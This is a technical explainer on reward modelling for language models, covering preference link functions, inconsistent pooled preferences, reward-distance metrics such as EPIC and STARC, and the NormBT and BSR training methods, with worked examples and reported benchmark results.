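The answer depends on what we assume about human error. Suppose each person perceives a response's quality as its reward plus a random error, and chooses the response that seems better. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, then the logistic function links reward gaps to preference rates, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If they have a normal distribution, the cumulative normal curve replaces the logistic function, which gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The table extends the example to longer chains of responses, each preferred to the next 73.1 per cent of the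 time.

| Steps between the two responses | Logistic link | Normal link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% |

Even a researcher who knew the two single-step rates exactly would need about 4,000 comparisons of A with C to separate 88.1 from 89.1 per cent by two standard errors. The relative difference between the predictions is larger for responses that are far apart, where the logistic link predicts more than twice as many upsets as the other link, but both links predict few upsets there. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), which cites studies from 1967 and 1992, the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

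Many preference datasets can't be used to test the assumption directly because they contain only two responses per prompt. With a single pair, any increasing link can match the preference rate exactly, given the right reward gap. A direct test needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with many judgements of every pair. Without these, the only evidence about the link is how well one network fits many prompts at once, and a poor fit could equally be due to the network.

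### When the size of a gap matters

The choice of link does not affect a method that uses only the order of the scores. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a developer generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the scores does not change which response has the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does use the size of the gaps. It usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the original policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ideal solution is

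$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels here too, but stretching the gaps between scores changes the policy. Suppose 99.9 per cent of people prefer one response to another, the original policy was equally likely to write either, and $\lambda=1$. The logistic link gives a gap of 6.9, so the trained policy favours the preferred response by 999 to 1. If we scale the normal link to match the logistic link at a gap of 1, the same preference rate gives a gap of only 5.0, and the odds are about 150 to 1.

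The size of reward differences also matters when scores are combined. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one reward head on preferences and another on ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and one version of their method averages the two. Suppose response A leads response B by 1 on the preference score but trails by 0.8 on the average attribute rating, so A has the higher combined score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 1 means a 73 per cent preference for A. With an unscaled normal link, the same preference would give a lead of only 0.62 and B would score higher, so even the response chosen by best-of-n sampling can depend on the link.

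### Preferences that no reward fits

Reward models usually learn from the pooled choices of many people, and these can be inconsistent even when each person is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

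Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with these rates to show why a single score fails. For any rewards,

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

The log-odds of a two-thirds preference are $\log 2$, so an exact fit would need the same sum to equal $3\log 2\approx2.08$. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair.

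A nonzero sum around a loop can also come from the choice of link, without this kind of disagreement. In the earlier example with normal errors, the preference rates of 73.1, 73.1 and 89.1 per cent give a sum of $1+1-2.1=-0.1$. No Bradley-Terry scores fit those rates exactly, but scores with a normal link do. The Condorcet cycle rules out every increasing link, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

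Pooling can distort the scores even without a cycle. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A 60 per cent majority then prefers A to each of the others. But if every pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model puts B about 0.3 above A. It therefore predicts that 58 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do.

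This happens because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70 per cent, while A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. Dong and colleagues note that this ranking matches the result of a voting rule called the Borda count. If the developer removes C from the dataset, A moves ahead of B. The difference in reward between two responses can therefore depend on a third response.

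Missing comparisons can hide the inconsistency. If the dataset for the three-way cycle has no comparisons of C with A, the model fits the other two rates perfectly and predicts that 80 per cent prefer A to C, although the true figure is 33 per cent.

### What a finer representation changes

Dong and colleagues separate the error caused by inconsistent preferences from the error that arises when different responses share an embedding, and therefore a score. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled preference rate for a pair of responses and let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs with the same two embeddings. If $\mathcal L^*$ is the loss of a model that predicts every pooled rate correctly, then

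$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\Vert\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\Vert\,\sigma(r-r'))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the scores of the two responses. The embedding loss comes from merging responses that people judge differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences between the remaining groups of responses that the scores do not fit.

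If the embedding merges A and C in the three-way cycle, the merged group and B are tied on average, because two thirds of annotators prefer A to B but only one third prefer C to B. Equal scores fit this tie perfectly. An embedding that separates all three responses removes the embedding loss, but the cycle then causes an agreement loss. The table shows the losses with the best possible scores, averaged over comparisons of different responses.

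| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges A and C | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Separates all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

When preferences are consistent, separating responses has a benefit and no drawback. If 88 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, merging them adds 0.33 to the loss, while separating them adds nothing.

Dong and colleagues go further and argue that the richest representation can be worse than one of intermediate size. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the total loss, with one term for each kind of error. As the embedding becomes finer, the first term falls and a lower bound on the second rises. But this does not show that the total loss rises. In the cycle, the bound on the total loss falls from 0.056 to 0.018 when the embedding separates A from C, while the actual loss stays at 0.057.

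A finer embedding cannot raise the lowest achievable loss if the function from embeddings to scores is unrestricted. The function can give equal scores to responses that the coarser embedding mapped to the same point, and so reproduce the coarser embedding's reward.

The theorem also covers only rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the averaged rate $\tilde p$ for each pair. This condition can exclude the best-fitting reward, although Dong and colleagues call it mild. If people are evenly split between A and B and between B and C, but 90 per cent prefer A to C, the condition forces all three scores to be equal. The best-fitting scores put A above B and B above C.

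The experiments used synthetic preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. For the real data, the researchers embedded the items with pretrained sentence encoders, grouped items with the same reduced embedding and fitted one score per group. As the number of dimensions increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

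Overfitting cannot explain that last result, because the scores were unrestricted and the loss was measured on the same preferences used to fit them. Either gradient descent stopped short of the best scores or the finer groups did not simply subdivide the coarser ones. The paper also includes curves for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The policy in those curves was not refitted for each embedding, so its loss could rise for that reason alone.

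A finer embedding may still predict new preferences less well in practice because it leaves fewer comparisons for each distinct group, but the experiments did not test this. The decomposition is more useful for diagnosis. A high embedding loss suggests the need for a better representation, while a high agreement cost suggests the need for a different model of the annotators. In the cycle, no embedding helps, but a separate reward for each of the three groups of annotators would fit every choice.

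### Rewards that differ only on paper

Two reward functions can assign very different rewards and still encourage the same behaviour. Researchers have studied this mostly for agents that act in several steps. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward $t$ steps after the start multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. A better policy has a higher expected return.

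Potential shaping changes the rewards without changing which policy is better. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and replaces the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Each state's potential is added to the return on arrival and subtracted on departure. These terms cancel for every state except the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

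Suppose a robot with discount factor $\gamma=0.5$ can reach its goal through a corridor or a garden. The potentials are 2 at the start, 12 in the garden, and 0 in the corridor and at the goal.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to corridor | 0 | $-2$ |
| Corridor to goal | 8 | 8 |
| Start to garden | 2 | 6 |
| Garden to goal | 2 | $-10$ |
| **Return through corridor** | **4** | **2** |
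| **Return through garden** | **3** | **1** |

The step from the garden to the goal changes from a small reward to a large penalty, and the correlation between the two columns of step rewards is only 0.58. But the corridor is better by exactly 1 under both sets of rewards. Multiplying all the shaped rewards by 3 wouldn't change the preferred route either.

### EPIC and STARC

A useful comparison of reward functions should ignore such changes, so it has to give distance zero to some reward functions whose values differ. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that it should therefore be a pseudometric.

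Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first such method, EPIC. It works in two steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that removes shaping,

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent draws from chosen distributions of states and actions.

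2. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of transitions, and take $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ as the distance. It is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

EPIC does not use transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues show the advantage of this with two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a small grid. The same route is optimal under both if every move succeeds, but if the agent can slip, the best route under Cliff keeps away from the edge. Training a policy on the grid without slipping would not reveal this difference, but EPIC gives a distance of 0.27 between the two rewards.

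*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) instead compares rewards within one environment. It defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order there. One version first adjusts each reward by subtracting a fixed policy's value at the current state and adding its discounted value at the next state. If the robot's fixed policy chooses between the two routes at random, both rewards become $+0.5$ for entering the corridor, $-0.5$ for entering the garden and 0 for the final steps. The method then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size, which removes differences of scale, and measures the distance between the results.

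STARC also ignores changes in how reward is distributed across an action's possible next states if the average stays the same, while EPIC generally counts them as differences. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 in one and 0 in the other has the same average as 5 in both. Every policy has the same expected return under both versions, unless the probabilities change.

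### What the distances guarantee

The practical question is how much an agent could lose by optimising the wrong reward. This loss is called regret. For EPIC, Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under the correct reward $R_A$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The constant $K$ is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the chosen distribution. The bound goes to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. In a world with 9 states and 4 actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that $K$ is at most 324. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor multiplying $\lVert R_A\rVert_2\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$ can then exceed 500,000, even though returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward.

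Skalse and colleagues object that the bound compares regret with the size of the reward, when it should compare it with the range between the best and worst policies' returns. Losing 1 point is serious if that range is 1.1 and trivial if it is 1,000. They prove that EPIC gives no bound relative to this range, whereas every STARC distance $d$ does. If $J_1(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $R_1$, and $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

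$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. A matching lower bound holds too, so a large distance means that some change of policy that looks harmless under $R_2$ would be costly under $R_1$. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this by fixing the environment, at the price of a guarantee that does not carry over to a different one.

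In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same kind of norm. These environments had only 32 states, so the distances could be computed without sampling. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, the sampled estimate of the STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct distance was 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, but their values did not indicate how large the regret would be. Skalse and colleagues suggest that sampling noise inflated all the estimates.

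### Which transitions the comparison covers

Any distance computed from samples depends on where the samples come from. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward called Mirage, for an agent that has to move around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with two rewards learned from simulated feedback. The last column shows the average return, under the true reward, of policies trained on each reward. Training on the true reward gave $-5.19$.

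| Reward | EPIC distance, random movement | EPIC distance, expert movement | EPIC distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | $-5.47$ |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | $-5.57$ |
| Mirage | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | $-30.4$ |

When measured on random movement alone or expert movement alone, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than either learned reward does, yet it produced by far the worst policy. A mixture of the two reached the misleading spot often enough to reveal the problem, but Gleave and colleagues had designed Mirage and knew what to look for.

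EPIC gets broader coverage by drawing states independently, but this means it also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as jumping through a wall. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data. It proposes DARD, which uses the environment's dynamics to choose more realistic transitions. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible transitions can still influence DARD. In their tests, its correlation with regret was 0.782, barely above EPIC's.

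### Applying the comparison to language models

For a language model that writes a whole response as one action, the prompt is the starting state, and shaping only adds a constant to every score for a given prompt. For a STARC-style comparison of two reward models, a developer can subtract each prompt's average score, divide each model's results by a single measure of their size across all prompts, and compute the distance between the two sets of results. Whether this is the right comparison depends on how the developer will use the scores.

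| Use of the scores | Changes that never affect the result |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Any increasing transformation, different for each prompt |
| Ordering policies by expected reward | A constant for each prompt and one positive scale for all |
| Training with a fixed KL penalty | A constant for each prompt |

STARC matches the second row. It is too strict for best-of-n sampling, where two reward models may be far apart but always give the highest score to the same response. It is too lenient for training with a KL penalty, because a reward model and a copy with all its scores multiplied by 10 are at distance zero but can produce very different policies. If the original policy is equally likely to write two responses whose scores differ by 0.5, and $\lambda=1$, training on the first model makes the higher-scoring response 62 per cent likely, and training on the copy makes it 99 per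 cent likely.

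## How distances between responses steer reward model training

Two reward models that give every response the same score can still learn different things from the same new comparison. The scores determine each model's prediction error, but the size of the update also depends on the distance between the two responses' representations, which can differ between the models.

### The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss

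Let $\Delta=h_w-h_l$ be the difference between the representations of the chosen and the rejected response. The constant $b$ cancels, so the chosen response leads by a margin of $m=w\cdot\Delta$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-q$, where $q=1-\sigma(m)$ is the prediction error, the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make. The error is 0.5 for a tie and shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows. Because $m$ changes with $w$ at the rate $\Delta$, the chain rule gives

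$$\nabla_w\mathcal L=-q\,\Delta,\qquad \lVert\nabla_w\mathcal L\rVert=q\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) published this formula in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, before Xie and colleagues did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* explains the size of the gradient by the error alone and calls the effect implicit hard-example mining. That explanation is incomplete for the reward head, where the size of the gradient also depends on the distance between the two responses.

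The formula is exact only for the reward head. For the rest of the network, the loss pushes the chosen response's representation along $w$ and the rejected one's against $w$, each with strength $q\lVert w\rVert$ regardless of the distance between them. But the same parameters $\phi$ produce both representations, so the gradient with respect to $\phi$ is $-q\,(J_w-J_l)^{\top}w$, where $J_w$ and $J_l$ are the derivatives of the chosen and rejected representations with respect to $\phi$. If the two responses are nearly identical, a parameter change that raises one score usually raises the other, and the pushes mostly cancel.

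Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound on its length. They assume that $\lVert J_w-J_l\rVert\le L\lVert\Delta\rVert$ for some constant $L$, which gives

$$\lVert\nabla_\phi\mathcal L\rVert\le q\,L\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

Under this assumption a close pair cannot have a large gradient, but a distant pair may still have a small one.

The paper calls the assumption smoothness, but it is stronger than ordinary smoothness because it bounds the difference between derivatives by the distance between outputs. It fails for the small network $h=\phi x_1+x_2$ with $\phi=1$ and $w=1$. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both give $h=1$, so their distance is 0, but their derivatives with respect to $\phi$ are 1 and 0. The gradient on $\phi$ therefore has length 0.5, although the bound would require it to be 0. If the assumption always held, training on two responses with the same representation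 could never separate them.

Xie and colleagues tested whether distance predicts gradient size in real networks by correlating the representation distance with the length of the full gradient of the margin. The correlation was 0.928 for Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it was 0.682 at the start of reward model training and 0.932 after some training.

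### How a correction reaches other comparisons

A reward model is useful only if a correction on one pair improves its predictions for others. Xie and colleagues measure the size of an update but do not calculate this transfer. The following derivation is not in their paper. It covers the reward head alone, with the representations held fixed:

1. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on a pair with difference $\Delta$ changes $w$ to $w+\eta q\Delta$.
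2. Another pair, with difference $\Delta'$, had a margin of $w\cdot\Delta'$. Its new margin is $w\cdot\Delta'+\eta q\,\Delta\cdot\Delta'$.
3. The step has therefore changed the other pair's margin by

$$\eta\,q\,\Delta\cdot\Delta'.$$

The inner product $\Delta\cdot\Delta'$ is an implicit measure of similarity between two comparisons. If it is positive, the correction from one pair also favours the chosen response in the other. If it is zero, the correction has no effect on the other pair, and if it is negative, the correction favours the rejected response there.

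This similarity depends on how the responses differ, not on their topic. Suppose two poems differ mainly in politeness, and so do two answers to a tax question. The poems' embeddings may be far from those of the tax answers, but a correction on the poems still carries over if the two difference vectors are nearly parallel. If the polite poem was also the longer one, the same correction will probably favour longer tax answers too.

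*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a closely related rule for how training an ordinary reward model changes the score of a single response. An update raises the score if the response's representation aligns with that of the chosen response, and lowers the score if it aligns with that of the rejected one. Applying this rule to both responses of a pair and subtracting gives the formula above. The paper contrasts this with implicit reward models, which compute rewards from a language model's own word probabilities. In these models, the effect of an update also depends on the particular words, so it may lower the reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one but shares few words with it.

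For the pair being corrected, $\Delta'=\Delta$ and the margin grows by $\eta q\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. The distance is squared because it determines both the length of the step and how far the margin moves for a step of a given length. With $\eta=0.01$ and the two responses tied, a pair at distance 10 gains 0.5 points, while a pair at distance 1 gains 0.005.

Over many steps the errors stop being equal, because the distant pair soon has a comfortable lead and a small error. If training used one pair alone, starting from a tie and taking small steps, it would reach a margin of $m$ after about

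$$\frac{m+e^m-1}{\eta\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

steps. For a lead of 2 points, this is about 8 steps at distance 10 and 839 at distance 1. Developers often train reward models for a single pass through the data, as Xie and colleagues did, so each pair contributes to only one step. A close pair then has to learn almost everything from other comparisons whose differences point the same way.

When the whole network trains, $\Delta\cdot\Delta'$ is only the reward head's contribution to the transfer. The other parameters add a similar inner product, between the gradients of the two margins.

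### Equal scores with unequal transfer

Replacing every $h$ with $Dh$ and compensating in $w$ changes the representation's coordinates but leaves every score the same. This is the gauge freedom described earlier. The transfer, however, changes from $\Delta\cdot\Delta'$ to $\Delta^{\top}D^{\top}D\,\Delta'$.

Suppose pair A has the difference $(1,1)$, pair B has $(1,-1)$ and the weight vector is $(1,-1)$. Pair A is tied and pair B has a margin of 2. We multiply the first coordinate of every representation by a factor and divide the first weight by the same factor. The table shows the result of then taking one step on pair A with a learning rate of 0.1.

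| Factor | Difference in A | Difference in B | Margins before (A, B) | Margins after (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,1)$ | $(1,-1)$ | 0, 2 | 0.10, 2.00 |
| 3 | $(3,1)$ | $(3,-1)$ | 0, 2 | 0.50, 2.40 |
| $\tfrac13$ | $(\tfrac13,1)$ | $(\tfrac13,-1)$ | 0, 2 | 0.06, 1.96 |

The three models gave the same scores before the step. The correction then left the prediction for pair B unchanged in one model, improved it in another and worsened it in the third. So distances between responses affect what a model learns next, even when its predictions do not determine those distances.

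The optimiser can reduce this dependence. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, so tripling a coordinate roughly triples its contribution to the transfer instead of multiplying it by nine. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the average of $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ would remove the dependence entirely, for the same reason that whitening does. The transfer would then depend on which comparisons went into the average.

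Distance affects only the speed of learning if the representations are fixed, the choices are inconsistent enough for the loss to have a finite minimum, and training is long. Training then reaches the same predictions in any coordinates. But reward model training is short, so the speed of learning affects the final predictions. Representations with thousands of dimensions may also allow some $w$ to rank every training pair correctly, so that the loss has no finite minimum. In that case, gradient descent slowly approaches the direction that maximizes the smallest margin for a weight vector of fixed length, and this direction depends on the coordinates. Close pairs often have the smallest margins, so very long training could give them more influence than distant pairs, the opposite of what happens in a single pass.

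### Distance and gradient size in real data

To separate the effect of distance from that of error, Xie and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference in reward, so that all pairs in a group had nearly the same error. Within each group, pairs that were farther apart produced larger gradients. They conclude that distance dominates the update. The comparison shows that distance has a strong effect, but not that it outweighs error, because the grouping removes most of the variation in error.

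The effect varies by task. Among RewardBench's categories, the reasoning pairs were closest together and had the smallest gradients on average. Safety pairs were much farther apart. In a typical safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so the two texts share little.

Many reasoning pairs differ by a single mistake. In one pair, both responses are programs that should return the largest prime factor of a non-prime number $n$. The correct program tests whether each divisor $j$ is prime, while the faulty one tests $n$. The texts differ by one character, but the faulty program returns 1 for every permitted input. If a reward model prefers the faulty program, the standard loss is likely to correct it too weakly.

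### Reweighting pairs by distance

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that falls with distance:

$$\tilde w=\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a running average of the distance between chosen and rejected responses, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\mu$ is 20, a pair at distance 5 gets a weight of 4 and a pair at distance 40 gets 0.5. The gradient on the reward head has length $20q$ in both cases. The training program treats the weight as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise the model could lower the loss just by moving responses apart.

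After each batch, $\mu$ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average distance. It has to keep changing because training moves the representations. The average distance shifted substantially in all of Xie and colleagues' runs, so dividing by the distance alone would also have changed the overall step size during training.

Dividing by the exact length of the margin's gradient would equalise updates for the whole network, but it would require an extra gradient computation for every pair. NormBT instead uses the representations, which are already available, so it adds almost no computation. When the model cannot fit every pair, the weight changes which pairs it fits best. The weight is the same whichever response won, so it does not change the preference rate implied by annotators' repeated judgments of a pair.

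### Results with NormBT

The experiments used Gemma 2B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, each trained on 80,000 pairs from either Unified-Feedback, a large collection from many sources, or Skywork, a smaller, curated dataset. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench with the standard loss and then with NormBT.

| Model and training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
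| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 95.25 → 95.81 | 40.35 → 39.80 | 77.97 → 77.97 | 75.41 → 80.71 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 95.53 → 96.93 | 49.89 → 49.78 | 81.69 → 84.19 | 71.70 → 76.93 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 81.28 → 83.80 | 73.36 → 73.46 | 82.43 → 82.50 | 77.46 → 80.71 |
| Llama, Skywork | 86.03 → 83.80 | 78.29 → 78.73 | 89.86 → 88.78 | 67.05 → 74.60 |

Reasoning accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. The largest drops were in the last setting, where chat accuracy fell by 2.2 points and safety by 1.1. Chat-Hard accuracy hardly changed in any setting, although its pairs are so difficult that Gemma scored below chance on them after training on Unified-Feedback. NormBT therefore seems to help with pairs that are close together, not with difficult pairs in general.

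The average over the four categories rose in every setting. For Llama on Unified-Feedback, the paper reports a baseline average of 75.24, but the four category scores average 74.70. If those scores are correct, the gain was 2.3 points, not the 1.7 implied by the reported averages.

Each result in the table comes from a single training run. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds, but only on a 40,000-pair subset of Unified-Feedback. The reasoning score rose by 5.16 points, from 65.34 to 70.50, with a standard error of 2.13, and the overall average rose by 1.46 points, with a standard error of 0.61. Both gains are about 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is only moderate evidence with five seeds. The similar gains in the four single runs strengthen that evidence.

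Xie and colleagues also looked at the RewardBench pairs that only one of the two Gemma models ranked correctly. NormBT's extra correct answers were concentrated among pairs with small distances, which fits the theory's prediction that the standard loss under-trains on such pairs.

They also tested other ways of controlling the updates, and variants of NormBT, on Gemma with Unified-Feedback.

| Training method | Reasoning | Average |
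|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| Layer normalisation before the reward head | 73.22 | 72.25 |
| Gradient clipping | 77.96 | 72.69 |
| NormBT without the running average | 65.04 | 67.78 |
| NormBT with cosine similarity | 75.37 | 71.88 |
| NormBT with representations averaged over all tokens | 70.97 | 69.68 |
| NormBT | 80.71 | 73.57 |

Cosine similarity and averaged representations probably do worse because neither gives the distance that appears in the reward head's gradient. The poor result without the running average is harder to interpret because removing the average also changes the overall step size, and the paper does not report a new search for the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which shortens a whole batch's update when it is unusually long, achieved almost half of NormBT's gain in reasoning. NormBT's gain had a standard error of 2.13 over five seeds, which means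 it had a standard deviation of about 4.8 points from seed to seed, so single runs cannot show how much of the benefit clipping provides.

NormBT can also be combined with other changes to the loss. Label smoothing treats each choice as slightly uncertain, which shrinks the error for every pair. Label smoothing alone lowered Gemma's reasoning accuracy to 72.28, but combining it with NormBT gave 80.96.

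The gains were mostly smaller on three harder benchmarks. NormBT raised the overall score from 57.87 to 58.98 on RM-Bench, from 30.08 to 34.17 on RewardBench 2 and from 50.82 to 51.33 on Preference Proxy Evaluations. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, accuracy rose from 29.49 to 32.46 per cent. Random guessing would get 50 per cent, so both models usually scored the wrong response higher. Too little training on fine distinctions would leave accuracy near 50 per cent, so these models must have learned to reward some feature that is more common in the wrong responses.

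The researchers also used the Gemma reward models for best-of-n selection on 1,000 prompts, with up to about 400 responses per prompt. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, standing in for human judges, then scored the selected responses. NormBT's selections scored higher than those of the standard loss and its variants. But the gold model was itself trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the reward models. They trained the reward models with stochastic gradient descent, so the results may not carry over to Adam.

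### What NormBT leaves unequal

NormBT equalises the size of the updates, but not how much they improve the margins. Its step on the reward head is $\eta q\mu\,\Delta/\lVert\Delta\rVert$, which raises the pair's own margin by $\eta q\mu\lVert\Delta\rVert$. A pair whose responses are ten times closer together therefore still gains only a tenth as much. Equal gains would require a weight proportional to $1/\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$.

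| Weight on a pair | Gradient length, distance 10 compared with distance 1 | Margin gain, distance 10 compared with distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (standard loss) | 10 times | 100 times |
| $1/\lVert\Delta\rVert$ (NormBT) | Equal | 10 times |
| $1/\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ | One tenth | Equal |

The argument that updates should depend only on the error does not determine which of these quantities to equalise. Choosing the last row would be risky, because a pair at a tenth of the average distance would get a weight of 100. Xie and colleagues tested only the middle row, so their results support it over the standard loss but not over other powers of the distance.

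NormBT does not remove the dependence on coordinates either. In the example with pairs A and B, a normalised step on A still leaves B unchanged in one coordinate system, helps it in another and harms it in the third. This is because the sign of the transfer depends on the angle between the two differences, and normalising changes only the length of the step.

The most serious practical risk is wrong labels. Two responses can be close because the model has missed an important distinction or because they really are almost the same, and in the second case annotators may choose between them nearly at random. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, labels for very similar pairs can be noisy and expensive.

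Suppose annotators pick the better response 95 per cent of the time when two responses are 40 apart, but only 60 per cent of the time when they are 5 apart. If the model starts by scoring both responses in each pair equally, the standard loss gives the reward head a gradient of length 20 for the distant pairs and 2.5 for the close ones, so the unreliable labels have little influence. NormBT with a running average of 20 gives every pair a gradient of length 10, and four in ten of the updates from close pairs are in the wrong direction. The problem gets worse as the model improves. Once the model correctly scores the better response 2 points higher, the error that scales the gradient is 0.12 if the label is right and 0.88 if it is wrong, so a wrong label produces an update more than seven times as long.

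Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it was small in their data, which consisted mostly of human-annotated or curated pairs and excluded pairs with equal ratings. Their argument is plausible for code, where a program either works or fails, but less so for two similar pieces of advice. One could test this by reversing more and more labels among the close pairs to find when NormBT does worse than the standard loss.

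### Keeping rewards centred

Hong and colleagues also studied representation distance but chose a different remedy. They found that the distance between chosen and rejected responses grew steadily during training, and that a long tail of very distant pairs developed. The length of $w$ stayed close to its starting value of 1, so the model increased its margins mainly by moving representations. They argue that variation in representation length makes reward models less reliable on new data.

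Their method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the square of the average reward in each batch. The gradient of this penalty is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every response. If a batch contains rewards of 10, $-10$, 1 and $-1$, the average is zero and the penalty has no effect on any of them. They describe BSR as a penalty on extreme rewards and give a gradient proportional to each response's own reward, but that is the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared rewards.

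The printed penalty can still reduce some of the spread. For random batches of $B$ pairs, with $s=r_w+r_l$ for the sum of a pair's two rewards, its expected value is

$$\lambda\left(\frac{(\mathbb E\,s)^2}{4}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{4B}\right).$$

The variance term discourages pairs whose rewards are both high or both low. It has no direct effect on the margin, since a pair with rewards of 10 and $-10$ has $s=0$. As printed, BSR mostly controls the additive constants that comparisons don't determine, including the separate constant for each prompt. Either the code uses a different penalty from the one in the paper, or the benefits come from controlling these constants.

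Hong and colleagues trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on choices made by a stronger reward model, then tested how well they ranked new language models' responses to new prompts. They measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. BSR raised $\tau$ by 0.001 to 0.024. The largest gain, from 0.587 to 0.611, means an additional 1.2 per cent or so of pairs were in the right order.

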